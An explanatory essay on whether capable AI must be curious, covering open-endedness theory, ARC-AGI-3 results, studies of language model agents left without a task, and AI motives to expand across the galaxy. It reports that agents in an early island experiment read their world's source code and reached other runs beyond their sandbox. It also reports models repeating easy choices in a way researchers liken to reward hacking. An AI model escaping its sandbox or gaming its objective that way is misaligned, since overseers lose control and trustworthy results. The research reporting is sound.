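A more ambitious argument holds that no AI could become superhuman without a process that keeps producing new things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define such a process from the point of view of an observer who tries to predict what it will produce. A system is *open-ended* for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable. If ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products, the two conditions are

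$$\text{novel:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{learnable:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

The first means that whenever an observer stops learning, something harder to predict is still to come. The second means that seeing more of the past always improves the observer's predictions. Suppose an engineering student has studied ten aircraft designs from some system. Her prediction error is 8 for the twentieth design and 12 for the thirtieth, so the designs are getting harder for her to predict. If she studies five more and her error for the thirtieth falls to 9, she is also learning from them. A mouse would learn nothing from the designs, and a far more advanced alien might find nothing new in them.

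The definition excludes both kinds of noisy television. A screen of steady random noise stops being novel once the observer knows it is random. A screen that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise stays novel, but the earlier kinds don't help the observer predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI would by definition do a wide range of tasks better than any person. People gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so such an AI must be capable of it too. They doubt that a fixed collection of human writing could teach this efficiently, because invention means trying things, seeing the results and adjusting.

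This is a good argument that a machine has to explore to learn what no human can teach it, but a weaker one about what the machine must want. The paper's first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the Go program, which kept finding strategies that were new to human experts and that experts could learn from. AlphaGo trained by playing to win against itself, and each improvement gave it a stronger opponent, so its new strategies were a by-product of trying to win.

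The argument also goes from being superhuman to inventing without end, but a machine that had become better than people at every task could stop inventing and remain better for a long time. Hughes and colleagues themselves accept that a system can be open-ended for only a limited time. They judge that AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, stayed open-ended for about a month of training before its novelty levelled off. They also worry that an open-ended system might get lost in obscure theorems or useless proteins unless people guide it, which is the same problem as in the maze without outer walls.

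Evidence from 2026 suggests that an AI can make discoveries without wanting to. Amayuelas and colleagues review systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which combine language models with evolutionary search and have discovered new mathematical algorithms. People choose the problem and the score, and the system looks for programs that score higher. The reviewers think a fully curious agent should also come up with its own questions. They find no system that meets all their conditions for this, so a system evidently doesn't have to meet them all to make discoveries.

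A recent experiment gives some support to the other side by showing that undirected activity can produce useful skills. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left AI agents on a simulated island for thirty hours without a task, then gave them four goals, such as building the tallest tower they could. These agents generally did better than agents with no experience of the island. When the researchers deleted an agent's notes on a technique, the agent did worse at the goal that required that technique. But the experiment didn't test whether thirty hours of deliberate practice would have helped more, and most of the agents had instructions describing them as curious.

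### Using novelty as a means

An agent that only wants to get out of the hard maze could read Lehman and Stanley's results and choose novelty search, which succeeds 39 times in 40, over a method that succeeds 3 times in 40. Lehman and Stanley similarly wanted solutions to the maze, and they had their program stop when it found one. Their summary of the lesson, "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them", is advice for someone who still wants to achieve those goals.

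An agent that didn't know which method suited its maze could alternate between them. Novelty search needed about 35,000 attempts on average when it solved the hard maze, so alternating would take about 70,000 at most. The extra attempts are a modest burden, and an agent could accept them without any love of novelty.

The harder case is when no record shows how often exploring is useful. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) credits curiosity with a key role in solving problems whose rewards are rare or misleading. An agent's estimates are likely to be worst on these problems. Suppose a machine that wants titanium cubes has examined 1,000 strange rocks without finding anything useful. Examining another would leave it with 1 fewer cube, and a useful discovery would gain it 500. If it now estimates the chance of such a discovery at about 1 in 1,000, the expected gain from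 another rock is only half a cube, so it should stop, whereas a curious machine would continue.

If the true rate is 1 in 300, the first machine has been unlucky, and the curious machine will gain about two-thirds of a cube per rock. If the true rate is 1 in 3,000, the curious machine will lose more than four-fifths of a cube per rock. Curiosity therefore helps an agent reach its other goals when its estimates are too pessimistic and hinders it otherwise.

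An incurious machine would also have continued after 1,000 failures if its engineer had given it a more optimistic starting estimate. It would still stop after enough useless rocks, whereas the curious machine would continue as long as the rocks were interesting.

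## Language models that explore on request, and what they do without a task

The programs in the previous section explored because programmers rewarded them for novelty. A language model doesn't need that reward, because a user can ask it to explore. In a *language model agent*, a program lets the model act by showing it an observation, carrying out the action it chooses, showing it the result, and repeating. During 2026 the best of these agents overtook the typical person at exploring small, unfamiliar games, but it is much less clear whether they would explore anything unasked.

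### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation set up a game studio to make the 135 games in its ARC-AGI-3 test. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, and nothing happens until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The designers also left out words, numbers and familiar conventions such as green for "go", so the player has to learn each game by trying things.

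Ten members of the public attempted each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them finished. For each level, they noted how many moves the median finisher needed. If that number is h and an AI needs a moves, the AI's score for the level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a cap slightly above the human level. Suppose the median finisher needed 10 moves. An AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 50 scores 4%. The official test stops an AI at that point, when it has used five times as many moves as the median person. Later levels count for more than early ones.

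Most people would score below 100%, because they get no points for a level they don't finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

### From under 1% to 100%

The designers tried four leading models on the test when they released it in March 2026, and the best scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the later scores, and a separate report gives GPT-6 Astra's results in two setups.

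| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning retained between moves | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

By mid-November, models from Google and Anthropic had also passed 97%. Other recent models did much worse. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored about 10% in September, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored under 3% in November.

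ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups. The standard one is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other uses the company's own software, which keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses older material when the conversation gets too long.

OpenAI had pointed out this difference in July, after investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The test software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of dropping it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC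 Prize, considers such settings fair if they are available to all users and were not developed for this test.

Memory matters so much here because information helps an agent only if the agent still has it when making its next choice. An agent that tried the unknown lever and immediately forgot the result would never recover the points it gave up. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score was therefore partly a failure to retain what it had found, rather than a failure to explore.

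### Searching every corner

A program can explore these games without understanding them. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize held a competition with a few preview games. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58%. It trained a small network to predict which moves would change the screen. Blind Squirrel came second with 6.71%. It mapped the screens it had seen and the moves that led from one to another. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, both tried as many moves as they could to find a winning combination.

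These scores are higher than those of the leading language models the following March, although the games were different. They are also about as high as this kind of search can easily get. In a room of 10 by 10 squares, for example, with four keys that move a token, trying every key on every square takes at least 400 moves. A person who guesses that the token belongs at the door might need 15. The search program would score about 0.14% for the level even if the test let it continue to the end.

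GPT-6 Astra explores much less and learns more from each move. It writes, in its own shorthand, rules for how the objects behave, then plans with them. In a separate trial where it could run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program to find its way, then added rules for combat and the patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what it saw.

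With its reasoning retained, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AIs to keep needing many more exploratory moves than people, even when they could solve the games. Programs that try everything still do, but the best language models usually use about as many moves as people once they have worked out the rules.

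### What a perfect score shows about motive

Every model's instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The goal of winning therefore comes from the prompt, and the model has to find out only what counts as winning. It doesn't need a wish of its own to do well, though the designers' remark that an agent sets goals partly from its "own intrinsic drive" might suggest that it does.

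The designer of each game chose the right answer to that question, so an agent with a strong drive of its own, such as arranging the coloured squares into pleasing patterns, would do badly. In its September report on Astra, ARC Prize describes goal-setting as identifying what to aim for when rewards are rare, and does not mention intrinsic drive. This is a better description of what the games measure.

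An agent that wanted only to win would still explore when it expected a test move to save more moves than it used, and a curious agent might well make the same move. The human testers don't help distinguish the two motives either, because each received at least $115 for a session and $5 for every game they solved.

If anything, Astra's efficiency suggests that it wasn't exploring for pleasure. OpenAI notes that models don't know how the test will score them, so as far as Astra knew, it could have explored more without penalty. This is weak evidence, because training may have taught Astra to finish tasks quickly, and even a curious person doesn't usually linger over the interesting questions in an exam.

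The scores are good evidence for the learning claim, that a capable mind must explore to learn, at least in unfamiliar places. To test the curiosity claim, researchers would have to remove the reason for exploring. They could explain a game's rules at the start, or leave the game open after the model had won, and see whether the model explored the parts it hadn't seen. The closest existing experiments leave an agent running without a task.

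### Agents without a task

A language model computes nothing until a program sends it text, so it doesn't wait or get bored between inputs. Every study of what these models do "when left alone" therefore depends on a prompt that somebody wrote and a program that keeps restarting the model.

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the model wrote a note that it received at the start of the next. The model could also save memories and send messages to a human operator, who usually only replied to the model's messages. Szeider told each model in the prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted.

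All 18 runs produced sustained activity, which Szeider sorted into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 runs | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 recalled how ants find food and devised a search method that marks bad routes with a "negative pheromone". It wrote a program to test the idea and, since it couldn't run the program, found four bugs by working through the code step by step. Gemini predicted in one run that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator. It reread its notes first instead, and called the failure a fascinating result.

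Obedience could explain most of this apparent curiosity, since the prompt also described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it must "proactively choose what to explore". The models couldn't stop either, because the program started another cycle whenever they finished one. Apart from the operator, they had nothing to examine except their own memories and what they knew from training, which may be why so many of them examined themselves.

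Some models behaved consistently partly because Szeider set them all to choose their words with very little randomness, which makes repeated runs more alike. Still, Grok 4 had one of the lowest randomness settings and followed a different pattern each time. Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for the behaviour as a whole. That writing includes a great deal about machines that become aware and wonder what they are.

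In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, repeatedly invent a task, carry it out and save a summary. The model could list, read and write files, but it looked through the files around it only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones.

When left to choose its own tasks, the model wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, and several programs that check for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues observe that these are common exercises in the text such models learn from. If the model forgot to record that it had finished a task, it might set itself the same one again. When a user asked for something more novel, it complied in the next run, then lost the request because it hadn't saved it. The study doesn't report how often these behaviors occurred, and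 larger models may behave differently. Still, writing several programs to check for square numbers shows little sign of a wish to find things out.

### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos and colleagues ran thirteen copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 without giving them a task. Each copy was alone on an identical simulated island with hills, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the program put the objects back and cleared each agent's conversation, but kept the files in which the agent had written what it had done and learned.

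The agents soon became very different from one another. One spelled its name in blocks, bowled with the rock, and built a heart in memory of the ring after throwing it into the sea. Another made a picture on the ground every hour for 25 hours, including a butterfly and a sailboat, and never stepped onto a raised platform.

Some of the agents investigated the island quite carefully. One noticed that blocks went unusually far when it threw them during a jump, and suspected that they inherited its speed. It predicted that its throws would be shorter while it was falling, tried one, and was right. Another agent recorded fifty rounds of juggling, then noticed that they had taken only 2.4 seconds, less time than one throw needs to come down. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules, although nobody was going to reward it for the correction.

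In early runs, before the researchers had sealed off the computer, some agents went beyond the island. They read the source code of their world, found other runs in progress and began to interact with them. This behavior is closer to wanting to see what lies outside than anything in Szeider's study. Szeider reports that none of the agents in that study asked for more abilities, though they also had no way of looking around.

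But the agents on the island had instructions to be curious. Each had a file called SOUL.md that included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." and described the agent as loving to explore and learn new things. Whenever an agent finished and waited for a reply, an automatic message prompted it to keep going and do whatever it wanted.

Without hourly resets, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. Even with the resets, some agents took breaks in which they answered each automatic message with a single full stop. The researchers suggest that agents will need less of this help as they get better at long tasks, so the idling may be a problem with long conversations. It might also be how the agents behave once the instructions lose their effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

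More capable models played more. An AI judge compared ten hours of activity from three sizes of Claude on four signs of play, such as inventing rules and pretending. On each sign, it gave Opus 4.7 about five times the total of the smallest model, Haiku 4.5. This could support the view that intelligence brings curiosity, but all three models had the same instructions to be curious, and a more capable model is usually better at playing the character a prompt describes and at thinking of things to do with twelve blocks.

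Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without SOUL.md and with a shorter prompt. This is the right way to test how much the description of a curious character contributes. It can't show where any remaining curiosity comes from, because the model has already been trained on a vast amount of human writing and then trained further by its developer.

### Curiosity as a trained trait

In its January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models, Anthropic lists curiosity among the traits it would like Claude to have. It also hopes Claude will approach questions about its own nature with curiosity and openness.

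In 2024 Anthropic described one way of training such traits. Claude wrote several replies to a message and ranked them by how well they fitted the character Anthropic wanted, and Anthropic trained the model on the rankings. This procedure favours replies that sound curious. It may also produce a model that makes an effort to find things out, but a model could learn to sound curious without making that effort. Scott Alexander had a similar fear when he imagined developers who reward an AI for seeming curious.

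If a Claude model explores without a task, it may do so because of the character its developer chose. That wouldn't show that a capable machine has to be curious, since another developer could choose a different character. In Szeider's study, models from different companies behaved differently when given the same freedom. This fits the explanation, though the models' training texts could also account for the differences in behavior.

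Ordinary conversations contain less curiosity. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) examined the questions that assistants asked users in four public chat collections. They counted a question as curious if it asked for a reason, an assumption, an alternative or something similar, as in "What else might explain this?" They didn't count questions such as "What format should I use?" or "Would you like me to continue?"

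Curious questions made up between 17% and 28% of the questions in each of the four collections. Many replies contain no question, so curious questions must appear in a smaller share of all replies. An AI model classified the questions, and people who checked 300 examples agreed with it 92% of the time on whether a question was curious. One collection contains replies that people wrote in the role of an assistant, and the others include replies from many older models, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

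Borah and colleagues measure how assistants talk and make no claim about what happens inside them. An assistant may ask "What assumptions are you making?" to help the user think, with no interest in the answer, and one that rarely asks questions may have learned that users dislike them. When 50 people compared replies, they most often preferred a direct answer, although they more often said that a curious question would keep them thinking about the topic. Companies that train their models to please users therefore have some reason to train them not to ask. In a small trial, an instruction seemed to be enough to make models ask more curious questions.

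### Giving up success in order to learn

A better sign of curiosity is a willingness to lose something in order to learn. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five language models in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions, each with a recipe of two or four ingredients, and guessed the ingredients and their order. The game reported only whether the guess had worked. It ended with a surprise test on every potion, and the people received no extra money or course credit for learning.

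A player who wanted only to see potions succeed would find one easy recipe and repeat it. There are 12 ways to choose two of four ingredients in order, so a player who never repeated a wrong guess would need 6.5 tries on average to find it. The player could then succeed on every remaining turn and finish with a success rate of about 96%.

People, by contrast, spread their choices widely over the six potions and succeeded on only 40% of turns, partly because they kept attempting potions they hadn't yet mastered. On the surprise test, they got 64% right. Many seem to have learned the recipes for their own sake, although some may have wanted to feel competent or thought the experimenters expected it.

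GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people while they could choose their potions, then did worse than people on the test. They preferred easy potions and tended to repeat the one they had just made. Molinaro and colleagues liken this to reward hacking, in which a program exploits a known way of getting a good result. By the lever calculation, repetition is also the best choice for an agent that cares about successes and has found a lever that always works.

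Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, got nearly everything right on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout but improved when the same puzzle was about acrobatic moves instead of potions, so its results may reflect difficulty with the game more than a lack of interest. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, also did not choose the way people do.

These differences count against the idea that curiosity comes with ability. GPT-5, a highly capable model, usually chose familiar options. However, the researchers had set it to do very little reasoning before it answered. When they had it think step by step, the gap between its success during the game and on the test shrank somewhat, but its choice of potions stayed much the same. Telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act as human participants didn't make either reliably behave more like a person, so a prompt can't produce every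 pattern of exploration.

Gemini's broad learning doesn't prove curiosity either. It may have treated the game as an assignment with six problems to solve. The game's prompt didn't state any reward, so GPT-5 and Gemini may have interpreted the goal differently, one as making potions and the other as learning how to make all of them.

### A drive, a habit or an instruction

An agent that explores without a task may want to find things out. It may instead be continuing a familiar kind of text, in which a character left alone on an island builds towers and names the hills. Or it may be obeying a prompt that tells it to keep busy. None of these studies can fully separate these explanations, and more than one may be true of the same agent.

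Amayuelas and colleagues argue that people should stop calling language model agents curious until the agents pass stricter tests. They point out that a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while it works, and only its input text changes. In their view, current agents therefore explore by trying varied things, without choosing actions for what they expect to learn. They propose four conditions for a curious agent, apart from the ability to come up with its own questions, and a test for each.

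| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| It predicts its surroundings | The agent states what an action will do, and researchers compare this with the result |
| It learns from what it sees | Its predictions about new cases improve more than those of an agent that hasn't seen the same things |
| It acts in order to learn | It prefers the more informative of two actions that serve its task about equally well |
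| It keeps what it has learned | Its predictions stay accurate when researchers clear its conversation, but not when they also erase its saved memory |

When researchers can't inspect how a system works, Amayuelas and colleagues recommend saying that nobody has shown that it is curious. They think it would be a mistake to conclude that it isn't.

Their caution is sensible, but most of the conditions concern skill at learning. The machine that delivers post could predict who sits behind each door, correct its mistakes and keep a list while caring only about letters. Keeping what one learns doesn't seem necessary for curiosity. A man who can't form new memories may badly want to know what is in a parcel, and want to know again ten minutes later. The agents on the island came close to meeting this condition by keeping notes, which is evidence that they learned but doesn't show that they wanted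 to.

The test for acting in order to learn is the most useful here because it holds the agent's other reasons constant. Suppose an agent has to leave a building by one of two equally good doors, and one door has a window onto a room unrelated to its task. An agent with no interest in the room should choose the door with the window about 50 times in 100. If the agent chooses it 80 times, researchers could make the other door slightly quicker and measure how much time the agent will give up to see the room.

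Researchers could also vary the prompt. If the preference appears only when the prompt describes the agent as curious, the agent is probably playing a role. If the agent still chose the window when the prompt called it impatient or let it switch itself off, the choice would be harder to explain as role-playing.

It is harder to rule out that a model copied the habit from people, because characters in stories look through windows too. In one version of their game, Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions and ingredients with invented words to remove the most obvious cues, and their main conclusions still held. But a model could have learned from human writing to investigate strange things in general, which wouldn't depend on any particular cue.

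The distinction between imitated and real curiosity may at some point stop mattering. People acquired their curiosity through evolution, and few people think that makes it less real. If a model gave up points to learn useless facts in many unfamiliar settings, whatever character its prompt gave it, it would have a drive in every sense useful for predicting its behavior, even if that drive began as an imitation of ours.

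## Advanced machines in a galaxy that looks empty

Over lunch in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. The Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, yet nobody has found a trace of another civilization. If machines arose elsewhere long ago and all of them wanted to explore the universe, some should have arrived by now. Some people conclude that advanced machines stay at home, but whether this is right depends partly on how hard the journey is.

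### How hard it is to reach the stars

The astronomer Michael Hart argued in 1975 that aliens have had ample time to cross the galaxy, which is about 10 billion years old. He estimated that the crossing would take 650,000 years at a tenth of the speed of light, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), an article on a website about interstellar flight. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) reports the astronomer Jason Wright's calculation that even probes as slow as Voyager could reach every star in the galaxy within 2 billion years.

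In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler added self-copying machines, an idea he took from the mathematician John von Neumann. Such a probe would travel to a star, build copies of itself from local materials, and launch them towards other stars. *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?* quotes Tipler's estimate that such machines could "explore and/or colonize the galaxy in less than 300 million years" with present-day rockets. The sender would have to build only enough probes to ensure that one copied itself, and would pay nothing after that.

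If the number of probes doubled in each generation, 38 generations would produce one for every star in the galaxy, so travel would take up most of the time. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, points out that the doubling can't continue for long, because probes surrounded by other probes soon have no empty stars nearby.

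Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated what it would take to reach other galaxies too. In their plan, machines take the planet Mercury apart over about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors power launchers that fire probes at every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram device that can copy itself, and most designs include a rocket for slowing down.

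| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Nobody has built a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from rock. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a one-gram acorn can grow into a large tree that makes more acorns, but they also repeat the calculation for a 500-tonne device. Collecting the energy then takes up to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the age of a galaxy. They are less sure about their rockets and dust. If dangerous dust were ten times denser than they assume, it would be hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies.

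A commenter at Centauri Dreams reasonably objects that nobody knows whether a real device could survive such a journey and keep copying itself accurately. The calculations rule out a shortage of time or energy as the obstacle, but not an engineering problem that nobody has encountered yet.

### Looking, settling and using up matter

A machine could send a few probes to explore space, settle near other stars, or take planets and stars apart for their material. It may have good reason to do one of these but not another.

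Instrumental convergence implies that most goals should give a machine some use for what space contains. Matter and energy are useful for building and computing, distance gives some protection against disasters at home, and information about other stars could reveal resources or rivals. How much of this a machine would seek depends on its goal.

| What the machine wants | Would it send probes to look? | Would it settle elsewhere? | Would it use up matter? |
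|---|---|---|---|
| As many titanium cubes as possible | Yes, to find titanium and threats | Yes | As much as it can |
| A library that survives as long as possible | Yes, to find safe places | In a few places | Very little |
| To understand the universe | Yes | Only where it must be present to learn | Enough for its instruments |
| Post delivered in one building | Only to watch for threats | No | Only to protect the building |

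Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, proposes a simple test for whether a civilisation should keep a backup near another star. It should do so if

$$pV > c,$$

where p is the chance per billion years that a disaster destroys everything at home, V is the value of what would be lost, and c is the cost of the backup. Ivliev calculates that getting a 10-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could gather in a matter of hours. If the chance of disaster is one in a million and the backup costs a billionth of V, the backup is worth a thousand times its cost.

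This test works only if the backup would save what the machine values. If an asteroid destroyed the office building, a copy of the post machine near Alpha Centauri would have no letters to deliver, so the backup would save nothing this machine values, however few resources the probe needed.

The test also leaves out the danger from the copies. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that self-copying probes could spread through the galaxy like an infection. If a machine thinks there is one chance in a thousand that its copies will gradually change and come back to destroy it, that risk is a thousand times greater than the one-in-a-million disaster it wanted to insure against, so it should not send them out. It could still send probes that can't copy themselves. Ivliev expects cautious civilisations to limit copying rather than give up probes altogether.

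Armstrong and Sandberg add that conflict could motivate expansion. If some groups within a civilisation wanted to explore or escape, a dominant group could send "police probes" to most of the universe to stop them, even if it had no other reason to go there. A civilisation content to leave the universe empty might also occupy it for fear that someone else would do so first. So a machine that wanted only to be left alone might spread as widely as one that loved discovery. It would have less reason to spread if it were sure that it had no rivals, but it might have to explore to become sure.

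### Machines that stay at home

In *The Superintelligent Loner* (2015), Kevin Hand, a planetary scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, doubts that a superintelligence would travel much. He says people explore for resources, freedom and curiosity. He thinks that becoming superintelligent would largely satisfy the last two motives, and that a single star system should eventually provide enough matter and energy for any calculation. A machine that could repair itself forever wouldn't need offspring either. It would have to move when its star died, but after settling near a small, long-lived star it might spend its time running simulations.

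Hand's loner is indifferent to settling the galaxy, but it would still explore. A simulation can only work out the consequences of what the machine already knows or assumes, and Hand expects it to check some of its results by experiment. To test its ideas about black holes, for example, it could send robots into one.

Hand's claim that one star system would be enough is harder to accept, because a machine that wanted as many digits of pi as possible could always calculate more with a second star. His account fits a machine that can finish its work or, like the satisficer with the levers, can have enough.

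The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio gave a different reason in *Scientific American* in 2024. Natural selection shaped living things to compete and spread, but they expect it to play no part in how machines develop after us. Walton's *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* quotes their conclusion that this later evolution "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all."

Walton, an Earth scientist, replies that selection acts on anything that makes imperfect copies of itself, if some copies do better than others. A machine spread across the galaxy would struggle to keep its copies identical, since a message takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. The copies would also have to adapt to local materials. The copies that spread fastest would become the most common.

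This is a good reason to expect selection among machines that are already spreading, but it doesn't explain why the first one would set out. It may even give that machine a reason not to, since Walton concludes that an AI determined to escape evolution would have to stay where it was. A machine that wanted above all to keep its goal intact might decide that settlements weren't worth the risk. Armstrong and Sandberg think the risk is smaller if probes fly straight to distant targets, because then the most remote settlement could be as few as two rounds of copying from home.

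Vallstrom argues for staying home on the grounds that extra resources often bring less and less benefit. In studies of people, life satisfaction rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. If a machine gained one point from each doubling of its resources, it would gain only about 38 points by going from one star to the whole galaxy.

But 38 points are better than none, and if Tipler is right, the machine could get them by building a few probes. Vallstrom therefore needs a second premise, that evolution favours cooperation, so old civilisations and their AIs would want a good reason before changing a galaxy so drastically. Most of the evidence for this comes from human societies, which have, for example, become less violent as they have grown richer. This evidence has little bearing on the cube maker, which values its trillionth cube as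 much as its first.

Diminishing returns do more damage to the argument for backups. Vallstrom notes that if each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each copy of a library has a 90% chance of surviving, two copies give a 99% chance that at least one survives, and with nine copies the chance of losing them all is one in a billion. A machine that cared only about preserving the library might stop after settling near a dozen stars. It would need more copies if a single disaster could destroy many of them at once, but wanting to survive doesn't by itself give a machine much reason to fill a galaxy.

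Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that rational AIs would advise against settling the galaxy if the main motives were prestige and romance. In reply, Ivliev accepts this about galactic empires but thinks some civilisations would still want backups and observatories. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to send a probe to every star within about 100 light-years.

Ivliev's *quiet expansion filter* is the proposal that few civilisations reach the stage at which AI can run an expanding industry in space without much help. For those that do, some expansion would take so few resources and be so useful that they would not all refuse it, though they would probably expand through small, inconspicuous machines. Since we have found no such machines, Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation near us reached that stage. The conclusion is weaker than it looks, because we would be most likely to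 miss inconspicuous machines. He grants that quiet expansion may be difficult to tell from no expansion.

### Waiting for a colder universe

A machine could have enormous ambitions and still do nothing for a very long time. Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that advanced civilisations may be *aestivating*, the biological term for sleeping through a hot season. They reached the idea by asking what the best possible future for a civilisation would be, and then applied it to Fermi's question.

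Their argument starts from a law of physics. A computer that runs for long enough has to erase information, if only to correct its errors. Erasing one bit at temperature T uses at least

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

of energy, where k is a constant of nature. Erasing therefore gets cheaper as the temperature falls, as thinking does for Dyson's creature. Empty space is now at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and in the remote future it should be about 10³⁰ times colder. A civilisation that stored its energy until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits. Unlike Dyson's creature, it would save nearly all its thinking for the end.

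Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no need to wait. They object that the hypothesis assumes a computer must dump its disorder into the background radiation of space, when today's universe is full of other places to put it. Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised the hypothesis fairly.

Suppose a machine has a hot rock and a cold one. Heat flowing from the hot rock to the cold one can drive an engine that erases the machine's unwanted bits and puts the disorder into the cold rock. The machine can keep erasing bits until the rocks reach equilibrium, when their temperatures are the same. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the rocks are from equilibrium, regardless of the temperature of space. If the machine can keep the rocks' heat from being wasted, it gains nothing by waiting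 to use them.

Waiting starts to help only after the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within that matter. The only difference left is then the one between its store of matter and the background. By Bennett and colleagues' formula, a store 100 times hotter than the background allows about 14 times as many erasures as one 10 times hotter, so waiting would be worthwhile. They warn that their model, like the hypothesis they criticise, leaves out features of the real universe that could change the result.

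If they are right, a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should start collecting matter now. Even if they are wrong, it has a reason to act before going dormant, because the stars are radiating away energy it could save. Aestivation therefore doesn't explain why a civilisation that wants so much computation would leave the stars untouched, although a machine with only one modest calculation to finish could stay dormant without using them.

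### Whether indifference can explain the silence

A commenter at Centauri Dreams imagines two aliens reading about self-copying probes. One asks why they would do that, and the other doesn't know. If civilisations are common, such indifference could explain why the galaxy looks empty only if nearly all of them shared it, which is harder to believe than two indifferent aliens.

If there have been N machine civilisations, and each independently had a chance q of expanding far enough for us to notice, the chance that none did is (1 − q)ᴺ.

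| Machine civilisations | Each has a 1% chance of expanding | Each has a 0.1% chance | Each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

If 1,000 civilisations each had a 1% chance of expanding, the probability of silence would be only about 4 in 100,000. For that probability to reach one half, the chance of expanding would have to fall to about 1 in 1,400, or the number of civilisations to about 69. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, notes that Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explaining the silence by a choice that every civilisation makes.

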